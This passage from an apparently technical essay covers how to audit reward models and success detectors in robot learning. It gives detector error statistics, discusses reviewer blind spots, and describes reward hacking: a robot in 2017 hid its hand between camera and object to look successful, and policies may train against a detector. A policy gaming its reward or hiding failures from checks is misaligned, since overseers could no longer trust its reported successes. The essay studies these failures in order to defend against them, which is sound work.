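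Larger audits still leave some uncertainty about a detector's error rate. *TOPReward* (2026) tested detectors on 150 successful and 129 failed rollouts, and its best version reached an AUROC of .965. If a detector rejected all 129 failures, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar failures it would accept would still be 2.3%. None of these tests includes rollouts from a policy that trained against the detector.

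### What a reviewer can miss

The calculations above assume that the reviewer always labels correctly. If the reviewer misses half of the false successes, the number of checks needed at a 5% false share rises from 59 to 119. If the camera view hides the failure completely, as when a robot in 2017 put its hand between the camera and the object, no number of checks is enough.

A reviewer needs information that the reward model doesn't have. An operator beside the robot can look at the scene from another side, which matters when success classifiers use only wrist-camera images, as in *PAKT*. For a remote reviewer, engineers could add a camera whose images never reach the reward model.

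Even a reviewer who sees everything may accept a bad rollout if asked the wrong question. In the drawer experiments, a reviewer who was asked only whether the middle drawer was open would have accepted the rollouts in which the robot opened both drawers.

RECAP shows that stricter labels can change such behaviour. In one experiment, Amin and colleagues counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar was centred and faced up, which the starting policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 rollouts each, the policy met this standard 97% of the time. To measure success rates, they asked raters to judge several aspects of quality and combined the answers into one verdict. In the espresso task, dropping the filter holder or spilling coffee counted as a failure.

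Some damage, such as a bent pin under a memory module, doesn't show on video. After HIL-SERL had assembled the parts of a computer motherboard, Luo and colleagues switched the computer on, and it booted. A test like this takes too long to repeat after every rollout, but it can reveal such damage.
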